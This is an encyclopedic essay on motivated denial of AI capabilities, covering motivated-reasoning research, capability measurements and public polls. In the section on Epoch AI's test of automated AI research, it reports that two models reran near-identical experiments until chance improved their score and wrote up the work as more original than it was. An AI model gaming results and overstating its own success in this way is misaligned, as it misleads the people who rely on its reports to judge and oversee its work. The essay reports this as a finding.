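# Motivated Denial of AI Capabilities

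## What denial of AI capabilities means

Capability denial means rejecting or playing down something an AI system can do, despite access to good evidence that it can. A capability is anything a system has been shown to do, regardless of its inner workings or whether the result is useful or welcome. The subject draws on both psychology and AI. Psychologists have spent decades studying how wishes affect the way people weigh evidence, and nobody can fairly call a doubt "denial" without knowing what AI systems can do.

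*When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) replies to a critic named Harper, whose account of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) the magazine considered literally accurate but misleading. Language models do learn to predict the next piece of text, but the magazine answered that this is one stage of their training and that a model fresh from that stage is nothing like the ones people use today. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March of that year, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was completing about half of the software tasks that would take a human expert around twelve hours. "It only predicts the next word" describes how such a model was trained. It cannot settle whether a program the model writes will run, and anyone who thinks it does has dismissed the ability without examining it. The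 Argument is Harper's opponent, so its account may not be impartial, and describing how training works is not in itself a denial of anything.

A claim about AI can also be a fair guess in one year and capability denial a few years later, as evidence against it builds up. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, recalls a New Yorker essay that treated ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, a program that had memorised the internet badly and made up the rest. The essay's first readers had far less evidence against that picture than someone who repeats it in late 2026.

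### Five claims that people run together

Take one ability, writing working software, and five things a sceptic might say about it:

1. AI cannot write working software.
2. AI writes working software without understanding what it is doing.
3. The software is not useful.
4. AI that writes software will not change the economy.
5. It is bad that AI writes software.

In the strict sense, only the claim that AI cannot do something, or the weaker claim that it can barely do it, is capability denial, and only when there is good evidence against the claim. A person can hold all the other positions and still describe accurately what AI does.

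Each of them also needs its own kind of evidence. Testing a program can't settle whether the model that wrote it understands the code, which is a question for philosophers and people who study the insides of models. The program can still work if the model doesn't understand it. Many people have nonetheless used the slogan "stochastic parrots" to treat a lack of understanding as a reason to ignore the program.

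One way to judge whether AI tools are useful is to look at whether people use them. The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine, cites a 2025 report by the security firm UpGuard in which more than 80 per cent of workers said they used AI tools that their employer had not authorised. This is decent evidence that workers find the tools useful, but weaker evidence that they are right about that. Even an AI developer can accept that its models have an ability and doubt the wider effects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can do well-defined research jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much as the company's coding and experiment counts have risen, because research has many other bottlenecks.

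Bregman agrees with critics that the web is full of AI-generated slop, that the training data is biased, and that AI uses a lot of energy. But he says their conviction that the technology was about to stop improving has collapsed. These views are compatible because the first concerns whether AI is good and the second concerns what it can do.

In practice, people make these claims together. The Philosophical Salon describes a "denialism" according to which language models did not work, produced only hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and were by definition useless or harmful. The political scientist Yascha Mounk also uses "AI denialism" more broadly than the strict sense, since he includes articles that call AI mere pattern-matching. Combining the claims confuses both enthusiasts and critics. An enthusiast shows that a model can write software and thinks he has answered a critic who believes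 it shouldn't, while the critic feels obliged to deny that it can. Both are mistaken, because employers who believe in a tool that works badly can still lay people off, and a tool can be dangerous because it works very well.

### Ignorance, doubt, dislike and refusal

Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023, caught it inventing a reference and never went back will probably underrate the models of 2026. This is ignorance rather than denial, because the person has not rejected any evidence, and the natural remedy is to show them some.

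Doubt responds to evidence, so a person can greatly underestimate AI progress without being in denial. Cotra's own forecast is an example. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human about 24 hours. The figure for the leading model was then about five hours. Within weeks a new model reached roughly twelve, and in early March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, even though the statistical uncertainty on the new figure, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, gave her good reason to hedge.

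Disliking AI or refusing to use it is even further from denying its capabilities. A teacher may ban chatbots from the classroom because the teacher thinks they write good essays. Distrust can also be sensible. In *Why do some of us love AI, while others hate it?*, Jones points out that algorithms have reproduced bias in recruitment, policing and credit scoring, and that people already harmed by such systems are being cautious rather than paranoid. Jones also thinks that threats to people's sense of their own expertise can lead to "outright dismissal of the technology". That is plausible, but the article is commentary and gives no data to support the claim.

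These distinctions don't explain why a person denies a capability. People can reject good evidence out of habit, or because they trusted the wrong expert. Calling the denial *motivated* adds a claim about its cause, and supporting that claim requires a theory of how wanting something to be false could make it look false.

### How wishes get into reasoning

The standard theory of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer.

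Accuracy goals usually improve people's judgements. In experiments Kunda reviews, participants who were told that they would have to justify their judgements to others, or that the judgements would affect somebody's life, relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, telling people this worked only if they heard it before they saw the information, which suggests that it changed how they took the information in. But accuracy goals do little for people who have no better method to fall back on, and in one study they made participants more likely to let irrelevant details sway their predictions.

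Kunda argues that people with directional goals, meaning those who want to reach a particular conclusion, try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer rather than simply believing what they like. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion and stop when they find some, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to different facts. A student who hopes to do well, for example, remembers past successes more readily than failures. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. The reasoning feels fair to them because every piece of it may be true.

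The theory also holds that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a respectable justification for it, and that strong enough evidence often forces them to accept an unwelcome one. If that is right, motivated denial of AI capabilities should be easiest where the evidence is mixed or hard to interpret. A novelist who would prefer that AI couldn't write can recall a dozen bad AI-written stories. It is harder to deny that AI can write code, because it is easier to check whether a program runs.

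Kunda acknowledged the main objection, which critics had raised in the 1970s, that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation. They argued that people drew the self-serving conclusion because their existing beliefs made it seem more likely. The objection applies equally to denial of AI capabilities. Someone who has watched several waves of AI hype come to nothing has reason to discount the next one, and may have no preference about whether AI is capable.

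Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, describes a form of motivated reasoning that comes from belonging to a group. He calls it identity-protective cognition, the tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to whether its conclusion fits the beliefs that mark one's own group. Climate change is the usual example. One person's opinion about it has no effect on the climate, but an opinion the group rejects can lose them friends and standing, so they have an incentive to reason toward the group's view. Similarly, a person whose friends or colleagues regard any praise of AI as a kind of betrayal has an incentive not to be impressed by it.

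Intelligence does not offer much protection against motivated reasoning. In Discover Magazine's interview *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says that goals can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some studies have found expert scientists judging evidence by whether they liked the result. He also warns that motivated reasoners tend to see motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with them. This warning applies to people who use the word "denial", because they can have directional goals too, as an investor with money in AI does.

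### Denial as a response to fear

Kunda deliberately left out studies of which information people choose to look at. Research on fear fills part of that gap. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) sets out a theory of fear as the basis for a questionnaire about AI. In this theory, people appraise a situation before they feel anything about it. They feel fear when they judge that something threatens what they care about and that they have little or no means of coping.

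The communication researcher Kim Witte turned this into a model of how people respond to warnings. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them, then whether they could do anything about it. If the threat seems serious, those who think they can cope accept the message, look for more information and act, while those who think they can't cope deal with their fear by avoiding or denying the message. The model predicts that if translators are told that AI will soon do all of their work and that no retraining will help, some will decide that the claim about AI is wrong.

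Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the full model have found no clear proof of it, although researchers agree that perceptions of threat and of coping affect persuasion. Their own survey asked 891 people in Germany about AI in lending, hiring and medicine. People who perceived more threat also reported more fear. Perceived threat varied with what the AI did, and was higher for AI that chose a medical treatment on its own than for AI that only recommended one. The survey did not measure denial, however, so it does not show whether fear leads to denial. The model is also awkward to apply to AI capabilities, because a person has to half-believe that AI can do the job before the prospect is frightening, and many frightened people presumably go on believing it.

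### What AI could and could not do in late 2026

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (and where Cotra works), updated its measure of how long a job AI can see through to the end. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and scores the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the simplest version of the calculation, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

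p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Asking for more reliability shortens the horizon considerably: with β at 1, the length a model can manage 80 per cent of the time is only a quarter of h.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, more loosely puts the time horizon at about a working week, and says it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures need some care because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the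 estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The models did worse on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models had been clearly below it a year earlier.

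Results from inside the companies were just as uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used similar company data to challenge forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, agents could handle real assignments of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The conversion is open to dispute, and Naam replies to its critics, including some who suspect that part of the assigned work was impossible for anyone. His argument is a good example of doubt that is not denial, because he calls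 the capabilities impressive and accepts the models' results on METR's tasks, but disputes how much of that performance carries over to messier work.

The clearest evidence of a limit comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Two models that had never seen the human paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after a correction for slower training. Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups made the work sound more original than it was. The overstated write-ups give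 honest doubters a solid argument, because they show that an AI's report of its own success is poor evidence. Owen and Bye still call progress "exceptionally fast". In the same season, the UK's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* noted that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

A *demonstrated* capability is one where a named system has done a stated kind of task at a stated success rate, and someone other than the system has checked the output. By December 2026, completing software tasks of about a day's work with a 50% success rate met that standard. Inventing a training method that matched a recent human one did not meet it, and a person who said so was reporting Epoch's result. The success rate is part of the claim because an AI that succeeds half the time can do a day's programming, but its work should still be checked.

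## How to tell motivated denial from honest doubt

Both sides of the argument about AI accuse each other of wishful thinking. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, sorts the denialism he sees in the press into three kinds: articles that call AI incompetent, that call it a "stochastic parrot" (a program that strings words together without understanding them), or that say it will hardly affect the economy. He dismisses all of it as "little more than cope". He considers the charge of incompetence the purest form, but his main example, the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, does not fit it well. She called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT, but she complained mostly about bias, falsehoods and loneliness, which shows dislike and refusal, and perhaps some ignorance.

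Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, wrote in Big Think that society was entering the first stage of grief, denial, because humans may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* had already used the stages to classify theories of AI. In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, Rosenberg called talk of an AI bubble a defence mechanism. He was writing in late 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had met with mixed reviews and commentators had declared that progress was over. His best evidence against them is that GPT-5 had just beaten every human team at the world finals of a university programming contest. That result is a good reason to think the commentators were wrong, but it isn't evidence that grief caused their mistake.

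Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Discovery Institute, replied in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* that Rosenberg had named no deniers. He also accused Rosenberg of shifting from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, an ordinary reaction to bad news, and so making critics sound disturbed before anyone had heard their arguments. Stevens accepts that a person who said "AI systems never improve" would be a denialist, so he and Rosenberg disagree partly about how many such people there are.

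In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, a reply to Mounk, the writer Freddie deBoer turned the accusation around, calling the longing for deliverance through AI "fundamentally emotional, not intellectual". He traced it to dissatisfaction with modern life and to the habit, common in every age, of assuming that one's own time is the most important in history. He also guessed at a personal motive, that Mounk probably had chatbots do much of his writing and felt judged by writers who didn't. Mounk objected furiously, and deBoer added a note saying he believed him. The guess had seemed natural to deBoer, but guessing at motives is unreliable because almost anyone can think of one for almost any opponent.

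### Why a motive does not make a belief false

Even if Rosenberg and deBoer are both right about the emotions involved, that tells us nothing about what AI can do. A translator who dreads losing her job may insist that a model mistranslates contracts, and the way to find out whether she is right is to check the translations. Judging a belief false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

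A motive affects how much weight a person's word deserves. If the translator would have called the model useless however well it translated, her verdict is no evidence of its quality. The same is true of a company that would have called its model brilliant regardless. But an argument that other people can check is equally strong whoever makes it. Rosenberg runs an AI company, and Mind Matters asks its readers for donations "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so each side had a reason to hope for the answer it gave. Stevens's point that Rosenberg named nobody is still correct, as is Rosenberg's point about the programming contest.

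### How far the evidence should move people

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change the mind of someone who only wants the truth. In terms of odds it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

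Disagreement that persists, or even grows, after people see the same evidence does not prove that anyone is biased. Suppose a new model passes a test of legal research that a competent model would pass 80 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the pass multiplies the odds that the model is competent by 4. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. Someone who began at 50 per cent, or even odds, should move to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 49.

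Another person also starts at 50 per cent but wants the claim to be false. He finds fault with the test and treats the likelihood ratio as 1.5, so he moves only to 60 per cent. He seems more open-minded than the honest sceptic at 31 per cent, although only he has misread the evidence.

More evidence helps to distinguish honest doubt from motivated denial. If the model passes three independent tests of the same strength, the honest sceptic who began 10 per cent confident that it has the capability should reach about 88 per cent, while the motivated reasoner who began at 50 per cent and discounts every test in the same way reaches about 77 per cent. Discounting has a longer-lasting effect than an honest low starting point because it weakens each new piece of evidence.

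People can also discount evidence honestly. Suppose a third person starts at 50 per cent and thinks there is an even chance that the test questions leaked into the model's training data. If they did, she thinks the model would pass 80 per cent of the time with or without the ability. She therefore expects a model without the ability to pass half the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.6 and she ends at about 62 per cent. This is almost exactly where the motivated reasoner ended, but her conclusion is reasonable if her suspicion of a leak is reasonable.

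Motivated denial and honest doubt can produce the same survey answer, a problem Druckman and McGrath (2018) call observational equivalence in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. One climate sceptic may reject a scientific report because he wants to remain a sceptic, and another because she doesn't trust scientists. They think the difference matters because the two need different remedies. Better evidence from a source she trusts could persuade the second sceptic, but the first sceptic's motives would have to change. Someone who distrusts AI companies might likewise be persuaded by an independent test of a model's capabilities.

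### Experiments that can separate the two

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that two standard experimental designs often cannot detect motivated reasoning, though psychologists have claimed for decades to detect it in the laboratory. In one design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, so that it pleases some participants and annoys others. In the other, they give everyone the same information but attribute it to a friendly or a hostile political source. Both designs change how welcome the information is, but they also change other things that could affect how participants respond.

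The same three researchers explain the difficulty more fully in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), using an experiment by Dan Kahan. Participants took a short reasoning test. Kahan told some that people who accept climate change score higher, which implied that such people are more open-minded, and told others the reverse. Left-leaning participants thought the test more valid in the first case, and right-leaning participants in the second. This pattern could come from reasonable doubt as well as from vanity. Participants on each side may have believed for years, on what seemed to them good evidence, that their opponents were closed-minded, and it is sensible to doubt a test that gives a surprising result, just as it is sensible to doubt a thermometer that reads 40°C in a snowstorm.

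Tappin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by recording people's prior beliefs. In the first of their two studies, 501 Americans estimated the chance that each of 16 political statements was true. After each estimate they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be correct two times in three. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so Bayes' rule gives a correct updated estimate for any starting estimate. People who did better on a reasoning test ended up closer to the correct estimate, and Tappin and colleagues found little sign that they were more politically biased. This counts against Kahan's view that clever people are especially good at reasoning their way to the conclusion their group prefers.

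*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) solves this more neatly by giving people a message that contains no information. Thaler asked Americans questions with numerical answers, such as what the murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They had to choose a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. Good guesses and estimates improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

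A participant who has just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely has no reason to trust one message more than the other. The likelihood ratio is 1. Thaler's model of a motivated reasoner adds one term to Bayes' rule, which he writes in logarithms so that the parts add up:

log odds after = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × m

Here m is how much more the person would like the source to be truthful than lying, given what the message says, and φ is the person's susceptibility to such wishes. When φ is zero, this is ordinary Bayes' rule. In the experiment the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is also zero, so if trust depends on which message people see, the wish is the obvious suspect. (In the legal research example, treating a ratio of 4 as 1.5 is the same as letting a wish multiply the odds by 0.375.)

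The roughly 900 participants who favoured one of the two main parties judged messages that suited their party to be, on average, 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later. He could not exclude every other explanation, such as people making a hasty first guess and drifting towards their party's view once they think harder, though he found no sign that they spent longer on welcome messages.

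The design works for nearly any factual question with a numerical answer, so a researcher could easily use it for AI. The researcher would ask people what share of a set of programming problems a model solved, tell them the answer is higher or lower than they guessed, and see whether those who dislike AI put more trust in "lower".

News about AI never arrives in this form. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) designed a test that used realistic political information, based on the principle that the order in which people learn things should not affect what they conclude. They told participants which party tended to support a ballot proposition, either before or after showing them reasons for and against it. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, an endorsement should have mattered more when it came first, but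 it didn't. In a second experiment, they assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent.

Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people suppose and arises mainly when people have a position to argue for. If the same is true of AI, writers who argue about it in public, including both Mounk and deBoer, would be at more risk of motivated reasoning than their readers.

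Clear evidence also leaves less room for bias, as Kunda's theory predicts. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) used a national survey that was under way when a video unexpectedly came out about Partygate, the scandal over parties in the British government during the pandemic lockdowns. Even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower afterwards. Onishi argues that this happens when the misconduct is serious and well documented and it is obvious who is responsible.

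### Four tests

This research suggests four ways to check a claim that somebody is denying AI's capabilities out of motive. None of them is decisive alone.

A researcher can hold the evidence fixed and vary how welcome its conclusion is. Some experiments do this by showing everyone the same poem or picture and telling only some of them that AI made it. Given the criticism by Tappin and colleagues, a lower rating for the "AI" version is not enough to show a motive, because participants may honestly expect AI's work to be worse. It helps to ask what they expected beforehand. It would be better still to change only what they stand to lose, for example by persuading half of a group of illustrators that their contracts are safe whatever AI can do.

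Paying people for accuracy shows whether they believe what they say. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting they didn't know, sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. The blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter* quotes average reductions of about 55 and 60 per cent. Much of the original gap presumably came from people cheering for their party. If people stop denying an AI capability when they are paid for accuracy, they already knew better and were expressing a loyalty or a dislike.

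Denial is harder to interpret when it persists even though people are paid to be accurate. Thaler paid people for accuracy and still found bias, so some motivated beliefs are sincere. But ordinary mistakes also persist when people are paid for accuracy. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who get advice from AI become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate.

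Another clue is whether the doubter stated a standard beforehand. In Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria*, participants chose between male and female applicants for jobs that people associate with one sex. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex had, though they did not misjudge the applicants' strengths. When participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. A sceptic can make the same commitment by saying in advance what an AI would have to do to change his mind.

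DeBoer came close to doing this. In 2025 he published a detailed scenario in which AI disappoints, calling it plausible rather than certain. In it, coding assistants remain limited to editing and tidying code instead of writing whole programs. By late 2026, models were completing about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so that part of the scenario had failed. Anyone can check this because he wrote it down. Changing a standard afterwards is sometimes legitimate, for instance if a model passed by using a shortcut. But the person who changes it should explain why, with a reason they would have accepted if the model had failed.

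The remaining test is whether errors all run in one direction. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, unless something pushes them all one way. In Thaler's experiment, the lying source always told people whose answers were too high that they were too low, and vice versa, which encouraged them to move further from the truth. People trusted this source 6 percentage points more than the truthful one on political questions, but not on neutral questions.

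Wishful thinking is only one possible cause of errors that all lean the same way. Rosenberg cites a survey from late 2019 and early 2020 in which computer scientists gave a 75 per cent chance that AI would be able to write simple programs by 2033. It could do so many years earlier. Some of them may have hoped that it wouldn't, but more likely they assumed that progress would continue at about its old pace, which makes every forecast more cautious. Cotra underestimated AI in 2026 despite working for an organisation that measures it. It is more useful to compare people who have the same information but different stakes. If illustrators underrate AI pictures by much more than equally well-informed people in other trades, a motive becomes a more likely explanation.

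### Good reasons to doubt

A person can pass all four tests and still doubt much of what people say about AI, and one honest reason is that AI's abilities are uneven. A lawyer who can draft a difficult contract can almost certainly copy out a quotation correctly, but the same inference is unsafe for a chatbot. Mounk, who thinks AI rivals all but the most gifted humans in most fields, admits that when he asks a chatbot for a quotation he half remembers, it tends to invent a perfect one. DeBoer points out that ChatGPT lost at chess to a games console from 1978. Success or failure on one task is therefore weaker evidence about the next task than it would be for a person. Sceptics sometimes forget that this applies to failure. Losing a game of chess is weak evidence about whether a model can write a working program.

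Confident errors are another reason for honest doubt. DeBoer mixed up two contestants when he asked ChatGPT about an old television show, and it assured him that his false memory was correct. He cares less about how often this happens than about how unpredictable it is, since a user who has to check every answer loses much of the benefit. The problem persisted in late 2026, as the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test of AI research showed. A model may answer many questions correctly and still give confident, wrong answers to others. Someone who has seen a model do this has good reason to distrust its answers, but less reason to distrust those of every other model.

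Doubters can also point out that if a language model's training text includes a test's questions and answers, a high score may show only that the model memorized them. This is a serious worry for an old exam with answers all over the internet, and a much smaller one for questions written last week and kept private. Epoch AI guarded against it by choosing models that had never been exposed to the human method they were supposed to match. A sceptic who suspects a leak should be able to say how the answers could have got out, and should become less sceptical when a fresh test gives the same result.

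Finally, AI companies profit when people think highly of their products. DeBoer complains that technology journalists fill their programmes with guests who have money in AI. Even warnings about AI can serve a company's interests. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block competitors who give their models away. Calling a model too dangerous to share also makes it sound impressively capable. ISACA's *The Reality of AI Oversold and Underdelivered* warns businesses that systems that work well in a demonstration may fail in messier conditions. All this is a reason to discount a company's claims about its own model when nobody else can check them, but a much weaker reason to discount a result that outsiders have reproduced. A sceptic who discounts both equally can't explain this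 by the company's interests.

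## What the public thinks AI can do

Mounk, deBoer and Rosenberg all argue about AI in public, and polls give some idea of what their readers believe. A few polls cover what people think AI can do. Most cover how people feel about it, which is little help here because a person can fear AI without underrating it.

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than the average person. 33 per cent said better, 29 per cent said worse and 25 per cent said about the same. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44 per cent thought AI was better than people and 18 per cent thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33 per cent thought it was better and 28 per cent thought it was worse. Creativity was the only area where more respondents thought AI was worse (37 per cent) than better (25 per cent).

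So flat denial is a minority view at most. Even 29 per cent is probably an overestimate, because YouGov asked about *thinking*. Someone who believes that AI doesn't think at all may answer "worse" and still accept that it writes working programs. Some respondents were presumably answering a question about whether machines have minds, since AI's lead over toddlers was only 45 percentage points, and hardly anybody can expect a toddler to beat a chatbot at a written test.

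Other respondents used their ratings of AI to insult people. AI led the average person by 4 points, but it led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15. Those two parties account for nearly two-thirds of the sample, so the leads are hard to reconcile unless independents are much smarter than members of either party. A more likely explanation is that partisans were much more willing to rate AI above the other party than above their own. This resembles the partisan cheerleading that Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found when they paid people for correct answers, and it means that ratings of AI partly reflect what respondents think of the people it is compared with.

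YouGov also asked people to compare AI's thinking with their own and with that of 13 public figures. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only public figure whom more respondents placed above AI than below it. More respondents also rated AI's thinking as better than their own than rated it as worse, which counts against the view that most people deny AI's abilities out of personal pride.

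### Ability at particular jobs

Questions about named jobs are less open to interpretation than questions about thinking. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,122 adult citizens that August, respondents compared AI with people who do each job professionally. The table combines "much better" with "somewhat better" and "much worse" with "somewhat worse".

| Job | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
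|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% | 14% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

Fifteen per cent of respondents said AI was *much* worse than professionals at creating software. This is about the closest the poll comes to measuring outright denial of that ability, but it is only a rough measure. In the summer of 2025 the best models failed at most programming jobs that take a person a full day, so "worse than a professional" was a defensible answer. Another one in five respondents weren't sure, which isn't denial either.

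People also rated AI differently across jobs, highest at translation and software, where its record was strong, and lowest at therapy. Somebody who rejected all of AI's abilities would not have made such distinctions. These ratings might still reflect a wish, if people care more about keeping therapists human than translators. Respondents gave a similar ordering when YouGov asked them to look ten years ahead. Forty-four per cent expected AI to be better than professionals at creating software by then and 19 per cent expected it to be worse, but 54 per cent expected it to be worse at stand-up comedy and 58 per cent at complex ethical decisions.

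### How people think chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about what chatbots are and how they work. The education researcher Mishra (2026) reanalysed their data in *How do people think AI works?*. Most respondents (86 per cent) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 39 per cent chose the answer that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it. Asked what a chatbot does when it is given a question, 45 per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent said it follows a prewritten script, and 6 per cent said a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28 per cent chose the answer that the survey counted as correct, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next.

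Mishra worries that people who think of a chatbot as a database will trust it too much, because they take its answers for verified facts. That seems right, but the same belief could also make people trust chatbots too little, since a database can't write a new program. People who hold this belief would likely overrate chatbots as a source of facts and underrate them at anything new. YouGov found roughly this pattern a year later, when respondents put AI far ahead on factual knowledge and behind on creativity. However, the two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show that thinking of AI as a database leads people to rate it this way.

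Knowing the "correct" answer may not help much either. A person could choose it on the Searchlight survey, then make the mistake The Argument warned about and conclude that a machine that only guesses words can't do anything difficult.

People seem to learn little about how chatbots work by using them. Among regular users in the Searchlight data, 27 per cent knew that a chatbot guesses the next words, while 44 per cent thought it looked up answers in a database. About half of all respondents knew that AI can make things up (52 per cent of non-users and 49 per cent of users, a difference that could easily be chance). YouGov (2026) found in April that 34 per cent of Americans, and only 41 per cent of those who used AI daily, could say what "LLM" (large language model) stands for. People who don't know these things can still recognise that a chatbot has written a decent letter.

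### The public compared with specialists

If the public doubts AI because it lacks information, experts should rate AI higher, especially where there is more to know. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly supports this. In 2024 the centre asked American adults, and experts who had written or presented work at AI conferences, whether the AI of the time would do various jobs better than people employed to do them. For driving, 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the public said it would. For writing songs, the figures were nearly equal, at 16 and 14 per cent.

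If the public's doubts came mainly from a desire to keep art for humans, we would expect the gap between experts and the public to be large for songwriting and small for driving, which is not the pattern here. But so few experts believed in AI's ability as a songwriter that the public's figure could not have been much lower. The public was also less certain than the experts. When Pew Research Center asked whether AI would do better at customer service, 16 per cent of adults said they didn't know, compared with 4 per cent of experts.

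Experts are not a neutral standard for judging the public's views. About three-quarters of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with only a quarter of the public. Wishful thinking could lead an AI researcher to overrate self-driving cars, just as it could lead a taxi driver to underrate them.

A more recent comparison found a much wider gap on creativity. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among the public, 74 per cent strongly rejected the idea that AI models can be creative, compared with 32 per cent of practitioners. With only 76 practitioners, chance alone could move the 32 per cent by about ten points in either direction, but that is far less than the 42-point gap.

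A bigger problem is that Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people trade survey responses. Of these respondents, 83 per cent thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 56 per cent could not pick, from a list that included healthcare and research, one area where it did more good than harm. Respondents who see no benefit from AI in medicine may be letting dislike affect their judgement of its ability, but their number also suggests that the survey attracted people with a grievance against AI. In YouGov's more representative American poll, only 37 per cent thought AI was worse than people at questions requiring creativity.

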